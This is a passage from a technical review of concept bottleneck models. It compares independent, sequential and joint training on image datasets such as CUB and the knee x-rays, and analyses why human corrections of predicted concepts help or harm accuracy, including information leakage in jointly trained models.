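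The jointly trained version of this model reached 73.20%, slightly below the sequential version. This is consistent with the advantage of joint training in the table, because the joint version has to support several heads at once and Chen and colleagues do not report an ordinary joint model with all 112 concepts. Their ordinary joint model with 16 concepts reached 65.84%, while the 16-concept head of the sequential version reached 72.09%. But the sequential version's g was trained on all 112 concepts and the ordinary joint model's on only 16, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training regime.

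The choice of image network can also affect results. Chen and colleagues found that Inception-v3 scored roughly 5 to 10 points higher in F1 than ResNet-50 or a vision transformer. The data split matters too. They re-ran an earlier sparse concept bottleneck model on the official split because its original random split could let test photographs influence the choice of model. Its accuracy after the change was 53.75%.

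The number of concepts and the source of their labels have even larger effects. The joint model of Chen and colleagues identified 40.94% of the birds from eight concepts, 71.80% from 32 and 73.20% from all 112. All of these results use per-species concept values, which make the species much easier to identify than the original per-image annotations do. A difference of a few points between two papers' bird results is therefore evidence for one training regime over another only if the papers share the image network, the data split, the concept labels and the form of the head's input.

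## Why does the gap to an unconstrained model differ between datasets?

Concept bottleneck models perform as well as the standard model on the knee x-rays but worse on the bird photographs. A simple mathematical case shows what advantage a bottleneck can have, and its assumptions suggest what can cause a gap.

### A case in which the bottleneck cannot lose

Koh and colleagues compare an independent model with a standard model in a setting where every relation is linear. The input x is a list of d normally distributed numbers, each with variance σ_X². Apart from random noise, the input determines the k concepts and the concepts determine the label:

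c = xB + ε_C

y = cb + ε_Y

B is a d-by-k matrix of weights and b is a vector of k weights. The noise has variance σ_C² for each concept and σ_Y² for the label. To simplify the algebra, Koh and colleagues also assume that b and the columns of B have unit length, and that the columns are at right angles.

The independent model fits two linear regressions by least squares, one that predicts c from x and one that predicts y from c. The standard model fits a single regression that predicts y from x. Neither can predict the noise, so even the best possible predictor has a mean squared error of σ_C² + σ_Y². The excess error is the additional error a fitted model has because it was trained on only n examples.

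The standard model has to estimate d weights from labels that contain both kinds of noise, and its excess error is d(σ_C² + σ_Y²)/(n − d − 1). In the independent model, only the first regression involves all d inputs, and its targets contain only the concept noise. The label noise affects only the k weights of the second regression. As n grows, the ratio of the two excess errors approaches a limit that satisfies

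independent excess error / standard excess error ≤ ((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

Suppose that k = 10, d = 1,000 and σ_Y² = 1. If σ_C² = 0.1, the bound is 0.11/1.1 = 0.10, so the independent model has at most a tenth of the standard model's excess error. If σ_C² = 1, the bound rises to 1.01/2, or about 0.51. The bottleneck helps most when there are far fewer concepts than inputs and the concepts are less noisy than the label.

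The ratio alone doesn't show how much the total error changes. With σ_C² = 0.1, σ_X² = 1 and 10,000 examples, the formulas give a total error of 1.112 for the independent model and 1.222 for the standard model, a difference of 9%. With a million examples, the errors are 1.1001 and 1.1011. So the bottleneck's advantage in this setting is that it needs less data. This fits the knee results, where the sequential model needed far less data than the standard model to reach the same accuracy.

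In the proof, the independent model has a separate dataset of n examples for each regression, twice as many examples in total as the standard model. The extra examples don't explain its advantage, because a single shared dataset would lead to the same limit, since the errors of the two regressions come from unrelated noise.

Neural networks can show a similar advantage. Skirzyński and colleagues generated 1,000 images of completed Sudoku boards, half of them valid, and trained models to recognise the valid ones. Each of the 27 concepts is true if a particular row, column or block contains every digit once, and a board is valid only if all 27 are true. A model could leave boards unclassified, but it had to be right on 99% of those it classified. At the higher of two image resolutions, the concept bottleneck model classified 80% of the boards and an ordinary deep network only 3%. Skirzyński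 and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck makes the task easier by splitting it into detecting each constraint and learning the rule that combines them.

In the linear setting, x affects y only through c, so the concepts capture everything in x that is relevant to the label. Both regressions also have the right form, and k cannot exceed d because at most d columns of length d can be mutually orthogonal. Under these conditions the bound never exceeds 1, so the bottleneck model cannot do worse than the unconstrained model when n is large. A gap that persists on real data must come from something the assumptions rule out. The concepts may omit relevant information, the concept predictor g may be unable to predict them well, or the label head f may be too simple for the relation between concepts and label.

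### Missing concepts

Concept completeness is the degree to which the true concepts together determine the label. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) calls a set of concepts complete when the conditional mutual information I(Y; X | C) is close to zero, meaning that the input X adds almost no information about the label Y once the true concepts C are known. A set can therefore be complete even if the label remains uncertain, as long as the input wouldn't reduce that uncertainty. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that incomplete sets are the norm, because annotation is expensive and developers can't know in advance which concepts a future task will need.

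Mutual information is hard to estimate for images, so researchers usually test completeness through label accuracy. They measure the accuracy of a label head fitted to the true concepts, or of a trained model after correcting every concept. These tests are the same for an independently trained head.

Shin and colleagues used the second test on synthetic data with 100 classes and 100 binary concepts. Each class has a fixed list of concept values, and the input is a random linear mixture of these values plus noise. The classes come in pairs whose lists differ in only two concepts. When the model had all the concepts, correcting them brought the task error to zero. After Shin and colleagues removed a random half of the concepts, correcting all the others still left an error of about 13%.

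The design of the data explains this figure. The model can't distinguish the two classes in a pair if both of the concepts that separate them are missing, which happens for about a quarter of the pairs. For those pairs, it has to guess and is wrong half the time, so the expected error is about 12%. Almost all of the remaining error therefore comes from the missing information. The input still reflects all 100 concepts, so a standard model could in principle avoid these errors.

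In another experiment, Shin and colleagues flipped each concept value with some probability, so that examples of the same class had different concepts. This raised the error both before and after correction. But the inputs reflected the flipped values, so the classes should also have been harder for a standard model to distinguish. Variation within a class lowers the accuracy achievable from the true concepts, but it creates a gap with a standard model only if the input contains other evidence about the class.

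On real data, correcting every concept reduced the error to 0% on CUB but only to about 29% on SkinCon, a set of 3,230 skin disease images with concept labels from experts. The task was to classify the skin as benign or malignant from 22 concepts. Because 87% of the images are in one class, Shin and colleagues averaged the error over the two classes, so guessing would give an error of 50%.

The majority vote makes the CUB concepts complete by construction, so this difference doesn't show that they are better chosen. The 29% on SkinCon may overstate how incomplete its concepts are, because the label head was a single linear layer and an image may not always show whether a lesion is malignant.

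In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of completeness by changing only the concepts for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of ten kinds of clothing and accessories. The first version has eight concepts, such as "clothes", "tops" and "shoes". These can't distinguish a T-shirt from a pullover or a shirt, since all three are tops. The second version adds three concepts for the season in which people wear the item. They also tested the models on CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities' faces, where the task was to use seven other facial attributes to predict whether the person is smiling.

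| Dataset | Black-box model | Linear head on true concepts | Joint model, soft concepts | Two models with hard concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 8 concepts | 92.7% | 60.0% | 91.2% | 52.3%, 57.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 11 concepts | 92.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 90.7%, 90.8% |
| CelebA (smiling), 7 concepts | 78.5% | 84.5% | 79.3% | 81.4%, 76.6% |

The black-box model in the table is a standard model. The 60% accuracy with the eight true concepts is expected if they divide ten equally common classes into six groups, because a head can predict only one class per group correctly.

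The two hard models are 35 and 40 points less accurate than the black-box model when they use the incomplete concept set. Adding three concepts reduces the gap to about two points. The images, labels and image network are the same in both cases, so the missing concepts must account for nearly all of the larger gap.

The joint model stays within 1.5 points of the black-box model even with eight concepts. It is 31 points more accurate than the true concepts allow, which suggests leakage. So a small gap for a joint model with soft concepts does not show that the concept set is complete.

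Kalampalikis and colleagues provide a third test with a model that has an optional side channel, a direct path from the image to the label head. On Fashion-MNIST with eight concepts, the side channel raised accuracy from 57.1% to 92.4%. With 11 concepts, it made almost no difference (92.3% against 92.4%). A side channel can also compensate for badly predicted concepts, so a gain from adding one doesn't by itself prove that concepts are missing.

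Espinosa Zarlenga trained models on CUB with varying numbers of concepts and found that independent models lost more accuracy than joint ones when concepts were missing. With 22 concepts, an independent model classified 47.6% of images correctly, while a hybrid model that had 500 extra units with no assigned meaning reached 73.3%. Both models predicted the 22 concepts about equally well, so concept accuracy can't explain the 26-point difference. The hybrid also had a different training loss, but its extra units are the likelier cause because they can carry information that the 22 concepts leave out.

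Missing concepts can also reduce accuracy by degrading the image features. Skirzyński and colleagues tested an energy-based model that uses the same image encoding to detect concepts and predict the label. On a task where annotators had missed part of a relevant concept, removing the concept terms from the loss raised the model's accuracy by eight points. But on CUB and OAI, concept supervision improved the multi-task networks. The effect of the annotations on the features may therefore depend on how well the concepts cover the task.

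### Poorly predicted concepts

The tests of completeness use true concept values, but at test time the label head receives predicted ones. On CUB, a linear head given the true values identifies every bird, so the errors come from using predicted values, not from missing concepts or the form of the head. Two species may differ in a few concepts that are hard to see in a photograph, such as the colour of a belly in shadow. A standard model can still tell them apart by posture or proportions, but the concept loss does not train g to preserve such cues unless they help it predict a concept.

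Small errors matter more when the label depends on many concepts. Shin and colleagues found that a single wrong concept value on CUB came with a 25% increase in task error. In the Sudoku task, one wrong concept is enough to reject a valid board. If each of the 27 concept predictions has an independent error rate ε, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − ε)^27, or about 24% for ε = 1% and 50% for ε = 2.5%. When Skirzyński and colleagues reduced the image resolution, each concept detector's accuracy fell by only a few percentage points, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half.

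A person can correct the error from a badly predicted concept, but not from a missing one. In the synthetic data of Shin and colleagues, adding noise to the inputs made the concepts harder to predict, which raised the initial task error. Halving that error required correcting 17 concepts at a noise level of 2.0, but only two at 0.5. At 0.1, the error was already close to zero.

Skirzyński and colleagues compared the two sources of error directly in a task with images of fictional robots, whose body parts determine which of two types they belong to. The seven "oracle" concepts are exactly those in the labelling rule. Another set has 12 "discovered" concepts, which annotators might list after seeing only some of the robots. These include concepts that cover six of the ten foot shapes. The deep network classified 88% of test robots correctly.

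| Concept set | Bottleneck accuracy before correction | After correcting every concept |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Discovered | 77.6% | 85.7% |

With the oracle set, correcting the concepts takes the bottleneck model from 3.5 points behind the deep network to four points ahead, so poor concept prediction accounts for the whole gap. The main problem is predicting whether the robot has knees, which the detector does no better than chance. With the discovered set, the model starts about ten points behind. Correcting the concepts removes eight points of that gap, and the remaining two come from the missing foot shapes. Among the 40% of test robots whose foot shape did not appear in training, the fully corrected model was right on only 77%, compared with 92% of the others. Three other concept-based designs can pass additional image information to the label head, but none beat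 the deep network on this set, even with accurate corrections.

Adding concepts to make a set more complete can therefore make the final prediction less accurate if the concept predictor g can't predict them well. This is partly why Koh and colleagues dropped the eight rarest knee findings. There were too few examples for g to learn them accurately, and including them made the predicted grade less accurate.

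How the label head is trained also affects how much an unpredictable concept harms accuracy. Skirzyński and colleagues made their model more accurate before any correction by forcing its head to ignore the robots' knees, even though the true rule uses them. A head trained on g's predictions would learn to do much the same, so sequential training should have an advantage over independent training when g predicts some useful concepts badly. There is little room for this advantage on CUB, because the average concept error there is low.

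The CelebA results in the first table show that poor concept prediction doesn't always create a gap. The joint model predicts only about 80% of the concept values correctly, and it is five points less accurate than a linear head that receives the true values. But the black-box model is no better than the joint model, so there is no gap. Both use an image network that Kalampalikis and colleagues trained briefly and then froze. A fully trained black-box model might do better and reveal a gap.

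### A label head that is too simple

Even complete and accurate concepts are of limited use if the head can't represent how they determine the label. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present. A linear head compares a weighted sum of the two values with a threshold. No choice of weights and threshold gives the right label for all four combinations, but a small network with a hidden layer can get them all right.

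Error from an overly simple linear head is easy to confuse with error from missing concepts, because both remain after a person has corrected every concept. With only a few binary concepts, developers can separate the two using a table that predicts the most common label for each combination of concepts. The seven CelebA attributes have 2^7 = 128 combinations, and no head can do better than this table. If the table is much more accurate than the linear head, the linear head is too simple. The 22 SkinCon concepts have over four million combinations, far more than the number of images, so the table would be mostly empty. Developers would have to compare the linear head with a more flexible classifier on held-out data instead. Without that comparison, it isn't clear how much of the 29% error comes from the head.

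The head is an unlikely cause of the gap on the two most common datasets. On CUB, a linear head classifies perfectly when it receives the true concepts. On the knee dataset, replacing the three-layer head with a linear one left task accuracy about the same before any concepts were corrected.

The Sudoku results suggest that the way a head is fitted can also limit its performance. After people checked every concept on the boards that the models declined to classify, three of the four concept-based designs still declined 38% to 49% of those boards. Their heads still gave low-confidence predictions for invalid boards that break only a few rules. A linear head can represent the Sudoku rule by checking whether the sum of the 27 concepts exceeds 26.5. However, it needs large weights to give a confident prediction for a board that breaks two rules, because the sum falls only from 27 to 25. The fourth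 design, which gives its head a longer vector for each concept, produced more confident predictions for these boards.

A flexible head may still lack information if g outputs only a separate probability for each concept. Suppose an image shows that exactly one of two concepts is present, but not which one. The concept predictor gives each a probability of 0.5, as it would if the two concepts were unrelated and equally uncertain. If the label depends on whether exactly one is present, a standard model can predict it confidently from the image, but the head can't. This isn't a problem in the linear setting of Koh and colleagues, where the best prediction depends only on the expected value of each concept. Both hard models in the first table are meant to address it by modelling how concepts depend on one another.

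### The gap under each regime on other datasets

Few papers report results for all three regimes on datasets other than OAI and CUB. *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models* (Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou, 2023) does so for AwA2, TIL and CelebA. AwA2, the successor to the dataset of Lampert and colleagues, contains 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal and has the same 85 attributes. TIL consists of images of tumour tissue for cancer classification. For CelebA, Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou classified faces as male or female, a different task from that of Kalampalikis and colleagues, and changed the training data so that blonde hair was associated with women. The table gives task accuracy.

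| Dataset | Standard | Independent | Sequential | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AwA2 | 96.2% ± 0.1 | 94.9% ± 0.3 | 94.6% ± 0.2 | 95.4% ± 0.1 |
| TIL | 51.1% ± 0.9 | 47.4% ± 1.0 | 47.9% ± 0.9 | 49.6% ± 0.7 |
| CelebA, hair colour as in training | 96.5% ± 0.5 | 93.8% ± 0.6 | 93.8% ± 0.6 | 94.7% ± 0.5 |
| CelebA, more blonde men | 76.3% ± 1.8 | 76.2% ± 1.9 | 76.1% ± 1.9 | 80.1% ± 1.7 |

In the first three rows, as on CUB, the standard model is the most accurate, the joint model comes second, and the independent and sequential models are about equal. Joint training closes about half of the sequential model's gap on AwA2 and TIL and a third of it on CelebA.

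The gaps probably have different causes. AwA2 assigns attributes to each kind of animal rather than to each image, so the true concepts should identify the animal, as they do on CUB. Its gap of 0.8 to 1.6 points therefore more likely comes from imperfect concept predictions than from missing concepts. The gap looks small mainly because the task is easy. In relative terms, the sequential model's error of 5.4% is over 40% higher than the standard model's 3.8%. On TIL, Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou describe the annotations as neither dense nor especially relevant to the task, which suggests that concepts are missing. They did not test a head that used the true concepts on either dataset, so these explanations remain tentative.

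The gap also depends on the test images. When the test set contains more blonde men (last row), the independent and sequential models are as accurate as the standard model, and the joint model is almost four points more accurate. The standard model's lead in the third row may therefore have come partly from using hair colour as a shortcut, which stops working when the association changes. The spreads are almost two points, so the joint model's lead is less certain than the loss of the standard model's lead.

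Ordinary image damage, such as blur, snow and fog, had a smaller effect. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou applied seven such corruptions and averaged the results. On AwA2, the standard model's lead over the joint model fell from 0.8 points to 0.2, and its lead over the independent model fell from 1.3 to 0.9. On TIL, the standard model's lead over the independent model fell from 3.7 points to 1.8, while its lead over the joint model hardly changed.

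## How does each regime respond when concepts are corrected?

The comparisons so far mostly cover models without human corrections. When a person corrects the predicted concepts, the ranking of the regimes can reverse, because corrections give the label head true concept values and only the independent head has trained on those.

### An example with two concepts

Suppose the label is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Concept 2 always equals the label, and concept 1 matches it 90% of the time. The concept predictor g always gets concept 1 right but gets concept 2 right only 70% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to concept 1. The head f receives hard concepts.

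Independent training fits f to the true concepts. Concept 2 determines the label, so f copies concept 2 and ignores concept 1. At test time f receives g's prediction of concept 2, and the model's accuracy is 70%. If a person corrects concept 2, accuracy rises to 100%.

Sequential training fits f to g's predictions. Only the first predicted concept matches the label in 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of cases, and only the second does in 0.1 × 0.7 = 7%. The best head therefore follows concept 1 when the two disagree, and is right 90% of the time. Correcting concept 2 doesn't change the head's answer, so accuracy stays at 90%.

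| Training of the label head | Concept it follows | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| On true concepts (independent) | Concept 2 | 70% | 100% |
| On predicted concepts (sequential) | Concept 1 | 90% | 90% |

The sequential head's confidence is also wrong after a correction. When the two predicted concepts disagree, concept 1 is right with probability 27/34, or 79%, and a well-trained head outputs that probability. After a correction, a disagreement always means concept 1 is wrong, but the head still gives the wrong label a probability of 79%. Correcting a concept therefore brings back the mismatch that, according to Zhang and colleagues, sequential training avoids.

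Which head is better depends on how often people make corrections. If they correct concept 2 in a fraction p of cases, the independent model's accuracy is 70% + 30% × p, which exceeds 90% only when p is above two thirds. The trade-off also exists only if g predicts the more informative concept badly. If g were right about concept 2 more than 90% of the time, both heads would follow concept 2 and reach 100% after correction.

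A jointly trained head can have the same problem, and the label loss may also move the predicted concept values away from the true values that a person would insert.

### Corrections on the knee x-rays

On the knee dataset (OAI), Koh and colleagues corrected the findings in the same order for every knee. They set the order by correcting each finding on its own in the validation set and ranking the findings by how much this improved the predicted grade. This ranking ignores overlap, so two findings that help with the same knees can both rank high even if correcting the second adds little once the first is corrected.

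Correcting just two findings reduced the root mean square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, roughly a third below the standard model's 0.441. The independent model was slightly less accurate than the other two before any correction, but the most accurate after all ten findings were corrected. The same reversal occurs in the two-concept example. On OAI, all three heads receive numbers on the same scale, so the form of the concepts can't explain the reversal there.

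Corrections help only if g's outputs correspond to the named findings. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint model with a much smaller concept-loss weight, corrections slightly increased its error.

The weaker response that Koh and colleagues found with a linear label head on OAI is harder to explain. A mismatch between predicted and true concepts can't be the whole cause, because the response was also weaker under independent training, where the head trains on the same kind of values that a person inserts. The grade may depend on combinations of findings that a linear head can't represent. When g's predictions are uncertain, they are close to averages, which may blur these combinations and leave the three-layer head with little advantage. Inserting the true findings would restore the combinations, but only the three-layer head could use them. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation.

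The simulated corrections may also be more informative than a radiologist's would be. Zeros stand in for unassessed findings, and inserting them can signal a low grade to the head, even if a radiologist looking at the same x-ray would have recorded a small bone spur.

Most of the inserted values come from a single radiologist, and similar networks agree with the consensus grade about as well as individual radiologists do. Koh and colleagues therefore suggest that a radiologist and a model together might outperform either alone, though they say that showing this would require more careful studies with people.

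### Corrections on the bird photographs

On the bird dataset (CUB), Koh and colleagues corrected whole groups of concepts in random order. They couldn't use the validation set to choose an order, as they had for the knee dataset, because they had retrained the models on it. Many of the random corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird in question, and a large gain required correcting several groups.

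The independent model again responded best. Corrections also improved the sequential model, but not the ordinary joint model. Part of the difference may come from how Koh and colleagues edited the concepts. The independent head receives a 0 or 1, as it did in training, whereas the sequential and joint heads receive the 95th or 5th percentile of the concept's training logits as a substitute.

These percentiles correspond to different degrees of certainty for different concepts. The rarest concepts are present in ten of the 200 species, or about 5% of the photographs. If g correctly separates the photographs that show such a concept from those that don't, the 95th percentile of its logits lies at the boundary between the two groups. Confirming that the concept is present then sets its logit to about the lowest value that g gives any photograph showing it. For a concept present in half the photographs,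 the same percentile is among the highest logits. A correction can also weaken a prediction that was already right. If g gives a black wing a logit of 4.0 and the 95th percentile is 3.0, confirming the black wing lowers the logit to 3.0.

Espinosa Zarlenga avoids this unevenness by inserting +5 or −5 for every concept, which corresponds to probabilities of 99.3% and 0.7%. But g may rarely produce logits that extreme for some concepts, so the head may have been trained on few such values.

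The joint model whose head receives probabilities needs no substitute values. Koh and colleagues found that it responded better to corrections than the ordinary joint model, despite its higher error before correction (22.4% against 19.9%). The ordinary joint model's poor response therefore comes at least partly from using logits, not from joint training itself. The sequential model on CUB also uses logits, so the gap between it and the independent model may likewise overstate the effect of the training regime.

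The 2020 paper describes two different rules for correcting concepts when part of a bird is hidden, and the choice affects all the CUB curves. In the main text, a simulated person corrects a concept only if the relevant part is visible. In the appendix, the concepts of invisible parts become 0. Shin and colleagues tested the appendix's rule on photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have had no effect. The error rose to more than seven times its initial level. A black tern with hidden wings still has black wings in the per-species labels, so setting that concept to 0 describes a different bird. If Koh and colleagues used the appendix's rule, their curves understate how much accurate corrections help.

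### Later comparisons of the regimes

Shin and colleagues compared four versions of the model: independent, sequential, joint with logits and joint with probabilities. Corrections were generally most effective with independent training. Their explanation, like the 2020 paper's, is that the heads in the other three versions never train on true concepts.

In *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024) measured the area under the curve of accuracy against the number of corrections. At each step they corrected the concept or group that g was least certain about, meaning the one with a probability closest to 0.5. The table below divides each area by the number of steps (28 for CUB, 8 for CelebA and 85 for AwA2) to approximate the average accuracy across all steps. The results are for ordinary models, without the method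 the paper proposes.

| Regime | CUB | CelebA | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 94.8% | 35.0% | 98.9% |
| Sequential | 87.9% | 35.1% | 98.4% |
| Joint | 92.2% | 34.1% | 97.4% |

Independent training clearly leads on CUB. Its lead on AwA2 is small, partly because accuracy starts near 90% and stays close to 100% for most of the sequence of corrections. On CelebA, independent and sequential training differ by a negligible 0.1 points. That task has 256 classes, and the sequential model's accuracy stays below 38% even after every correction, so the concepts probably omit too much for any head to respond strongly.

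The sequential model's result on CUB shows that the problem in the two-concept example also occurs in real data. The independent and sequential models share the same g, so only their heads differ. When every concept is corrected, the sequential model classifies 93.9% of the birds correctly. The true concepts identify every species, so the remaining errors come from its head.

Joint training ranks above sequential training on CUB and below it on CelebA and AwA2. Averaged over the course of corrections, the joint model's concept loss was also lower than the sequential model's on CUB and higher on the other two datasets. Three datasets are too few to establish a cause, but the pattern suggests that joint training responds better where the label loss also improves the concepts. High accuracy before any correction also raises an average over the curve, so the average doesn't measure response alone.

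The response also depends on how complete the concept set is. Espinosa Zarlenga compared models on CUB with all 112 concepts and with only the 22 concepts in a random quarter of the concept groups. With the full set, correcting concepts improved joint models, but less than it improved independent ones. With 22 concepts, joint models hardly responded, whereas the independent model still improved. This happened with both logits and probabilities, so the awkwardness of editing logits can't be the only reason that joint models respond poorly. They had learned to predict the species from something other than the recorded values of the 22 concepts, so their heads could make little use of the corrected values. The independent model also had more room to improve because it started from a much lower accuracy.

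*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* reports correction curves for joint and independent models, with groups corrected in random order and results averaged over five repetitions. Before correction, the soft joint model was the most accurate of the four ordinary versions on CUB:

| Model on CUB | Accuracy before correction |
|---|---|
| Soft joint | 70.8% |
| Hard joint | 65.0% |
| Hard independent | 64.4% |
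| Soft independent | 63.9% |

Both hard models improved slowly over the first few corrections and reached high accuracy once most groups were correct. The soft joint model's accuracy fell in the middle of the sequence. Its average accuracy over all numbers of corrected groups was 54.4%, 16 points below its accuracy with no corrections. On AwA2 the average was 84.8%, compared with 87.6% before correction.

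This contradicts the CUB result of Singhi and colleagues, whose joint model averaged about 92%. One study chose concepts at random and the other by uncertainty, but that difference alone seems unlikely to explain a gap of almost 40 points. Differences in the concept-loss weight or in how each study edits the concepts may also contribute. Independent models respond more consistently across papers than joint models do, so a single joint model's curve is weak evidence about joint training in general.

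### When corrections increase the error

On the SkinCon skin-image dataset, Shin and colleagues found that corrections increased the error of the sequential model and both joint models, whichever method they used to choose the concepts. The joint model already had a low error before correction, and corrections failed to reduce it at any of the concept-loss weights they tried (0.01, 0.1, 1 and 5). The independent model improved, but a substantial error remained after full correction.

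Shin and colleagues suggest that the 22 concepts are too limited for the task and that the predicted values carry additional information, which binary corrections remove. Suppose g gives the same concept a probability of 0.6 in one image and 0.9 in another, and this difference happens to help separate malignant from benign skin. Changing both values to 1 makes the concept correct but removes the difference. The sequential model's failure shows that this kind of harm can occur even when g isn't trained on the label loss.

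A mismatch of scale between predicted and corrected concept values could add to the problem. Some SkinCon concepts appear in as few as 50 of the 3,230 images, and g may never predict such a concept with confidence. Suppose its predicted probability is typically 0.1 when the concept is absent and 0.3 when it is present, and that the concept's presence should add 2 to the score for "malignant". A linear head trained on these probabilities would learn a coefficient of 2/0.2 = 10, whereas an independent head, trained on zeros and ones, would learn a coefficient of 2. If a person then changes a wrong prediction of 0.1 to 1, the first head's score rises by 9 instead of 2, which may outweigh all the other evidence. This effect follows from the arithmetic of a linear head, but the SkinCon experiment doesn't show how much of the increase it explains.

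*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also reports that correcting several concepts with the 2020 procedure can increase the error of standard concept bottleneck models. It attributes the increase to irrelevant information in the concept values.

The quality of the "true" values matters too. Shin and colleagues trained models on CUB without the majority vote, then corrected concepts using the noisy per-image annotations. These corrections increased the models' error when concepts were chosen at random or by uncertainty. Even when the concept with the largest error was always corrected first, the models' error began to rise after about ten corrections.

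Correcting concepts can also reduce the accuracy of independent models. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* notes that revealing some correct concept values reduced accuracy, even when a search with access to the true label chose which concept to reveal next. It attributes this to the models having too few training examples of certain rare concepts, and to the search being approximate. Independent training gives the head true concept values, the same kind of input that corrections provide, but the training data may still contain few examples of a particular combination.

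### Choosing which concepts to correct

A person rarely has time to check 112 concepts, so the first few corrections matter most. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a method that selects one concept at a time for a person to label. It scores each remaining concept by how uncertain g is about it and how much knowing its true value is expected to change the probability of the current label. It then subtracts the cost of labeling the concept, so one that needs a radiologist ranks below an equally useful one that a nurse can label. The developers tune the weights of these terms on held-out data.

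On CUB, OAI and CheXpert, a set of chest x-rays, this selection method outperformed a fixed order of questions, which in turn outperformed random questions. The paper presents results for independent models and describes its findings for joint models as "qualitatively similar". The joint models received probabilities, so there was no need to choose replacement logits. The similarity suggests that the same selection method can work for both regimes, but it doesn't show that each correction improves both models by the same amount.

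Shin and colleagues also found large differences between methods of choosing which concepts to correct. On CUB, halving the error took 43 corrected concepts in random order but only 12 when they started with the most uncertain ones. When they corrected whole groups of concepts, it took 11 of the 28 groups in random order and 7 when they started with the most uncertain. Curves that count concepts therefore can't be compared directly with curves that count groups.

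The performance of one of their methods did depend on the regime. This method chooses the concept whose correction should make the head most certain of the label, and on CUB it did worse than random choice under sequential and joint training. This is probably because it relies on the head's confidence after a predicted concept is replaced with a hypothetical 0 or 1. In the two-concept example, the sequential head's confidence was misleading for such inputs. Even choosing the concept with the largest actual error, which requires knowing the true concept values, was not always best for joint models.

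### Corrections by people who make mistakes

Most of these studies simulate a person who never errs. Koh and colleagues call their CUB results optimistic for this reason, and *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* includes no experiments with people.

Skirzyński and colleagues compared perfect corrections with those of an expert and a language model on a version of their robot task. The table shows the accuracy of the concept bottleneck model with the oracle concepts. This model was 83.9% accurate before correction.

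| Source of corrections | Up to 1 concept | Up to 3 concepts | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 95.2% | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| Expert | 89.8% | 89.0% | 90.6% |
| Language model | 84.7% | 85.1% | 87.5% |

When all concepts were open to correction, the expert's corrections produced a gain of 6.7 points, half the 13.4 points from perfect corrections. Almost all of the expert's gain came from the first concept. These results show how much a simulated curve can overstate the benefit of corrections, but they do not compare training regimes.

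A model that responds strongly to true concept values may also respond strongly to false ones. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) scored models on how well the evidence for each concept was concentrated in its own image features. Models with higher scores gained more from correct interventions and lost more from incorrect ones. The same would apply to the independent head in the two-concept example. If a person reports concept 2 correctly only 85% of the time, the model's accuracy after correction is 85%, below the sequential model's 90%. The independent model is more accurate only if the person is right more than 90% of the time.

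People may also leave errors uncorrected. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) recorded whether participants changed at least one concept in each trial. They were much more likely to do so when the model had got concepts wrong, which suggests that they noticed some of its mistakes. But the fitted odds imply that a typical participant intervened in only about 12% of the trials with wrong concepts and 3% of those with correct ones. Without the participants who never intervened, the figures rise to about 35% and 10%. In the two-concept example, the independent model overtakes the sequential one only if people make corrections in more than two thirds of all cases. If they check only the cases where g is wrong about concept 2, correcting two thirds of those is enough, but that is still far above the rate in the study.

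## What else does joint training store in the concepts?

Joint models often respond poorly to corrections even when they predict the concepts accurately. A likely reason is leakage, where training on the label loss can adjust each predicted concept value until it also carries information about the label. Correcting the value then erases that information.

### Four values for one concept

Suppose a binary concept is present in half of all images and matches a binary label in 80% of all images. Whether the concept is present and what the label is are both clear from every image, so a standard model could predict the label perfectly. A head that receives only the true concept can be right at most 80% of the time. A jointly trained concept predictor g can get round this limit by outputting a different probability for each of the four combinations of concept and label, instead of one probability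 when the concept is present and another when it is absent.

| True concept | Label | Share of images | Output of g | Thresholded concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40% | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 0.6 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 40% | 0.9 | 1 |

Every output is on the correct side of 0.5, so concept accuracy is 100%. A flexible head can learn that 0.1 and 0.6 go with label 0 and that 0.4 and 0.9 go with label 1, so task accuracy is also 100%. If a person confirms the concept, its value becomes exactly 0 or 1. The head never received these values in training, but it will probably treat 0 like 0.1 and 1 like 0.9. Task accuracy then drops to 80%, even though the concept was already correct.

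This code lowers the joint loss when the concept-loss weight λ is below about 2.7. The cross-entropy loss on the concept is −ln 0.9 = 0.11 for 80% of the images and −ln 0.6 = 0.51 for the other 20%, which averages 0.19 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If g outputs exactly 0 or 1 instead, the concept loss is zero, but the best head can give the more likely label a probability of only 0.8, and its average loss is 0.50 nats. The code therefore adds 0.19λ to the joint loss and removes 0.50.

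The code adds less to the concept loss when its values are closer to 0 and 1. With outputs of 0.01, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.99, the concept loss is only 0.018 nats, and the code lowers the total loss for λ up to about 27. In principle no finite λ rules the code out, because the values can always move closer to 0 and 1. In practice the head has to distinguish the values, and 0.95 and 0.99 differ by only 0.04. Their logits, 2.9 and 4.6, are much easier to separate. This is consistent with *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025), which found that joint models with logits leaked more than joint models with probabilities, even at the values of λ where each kind leaked least.

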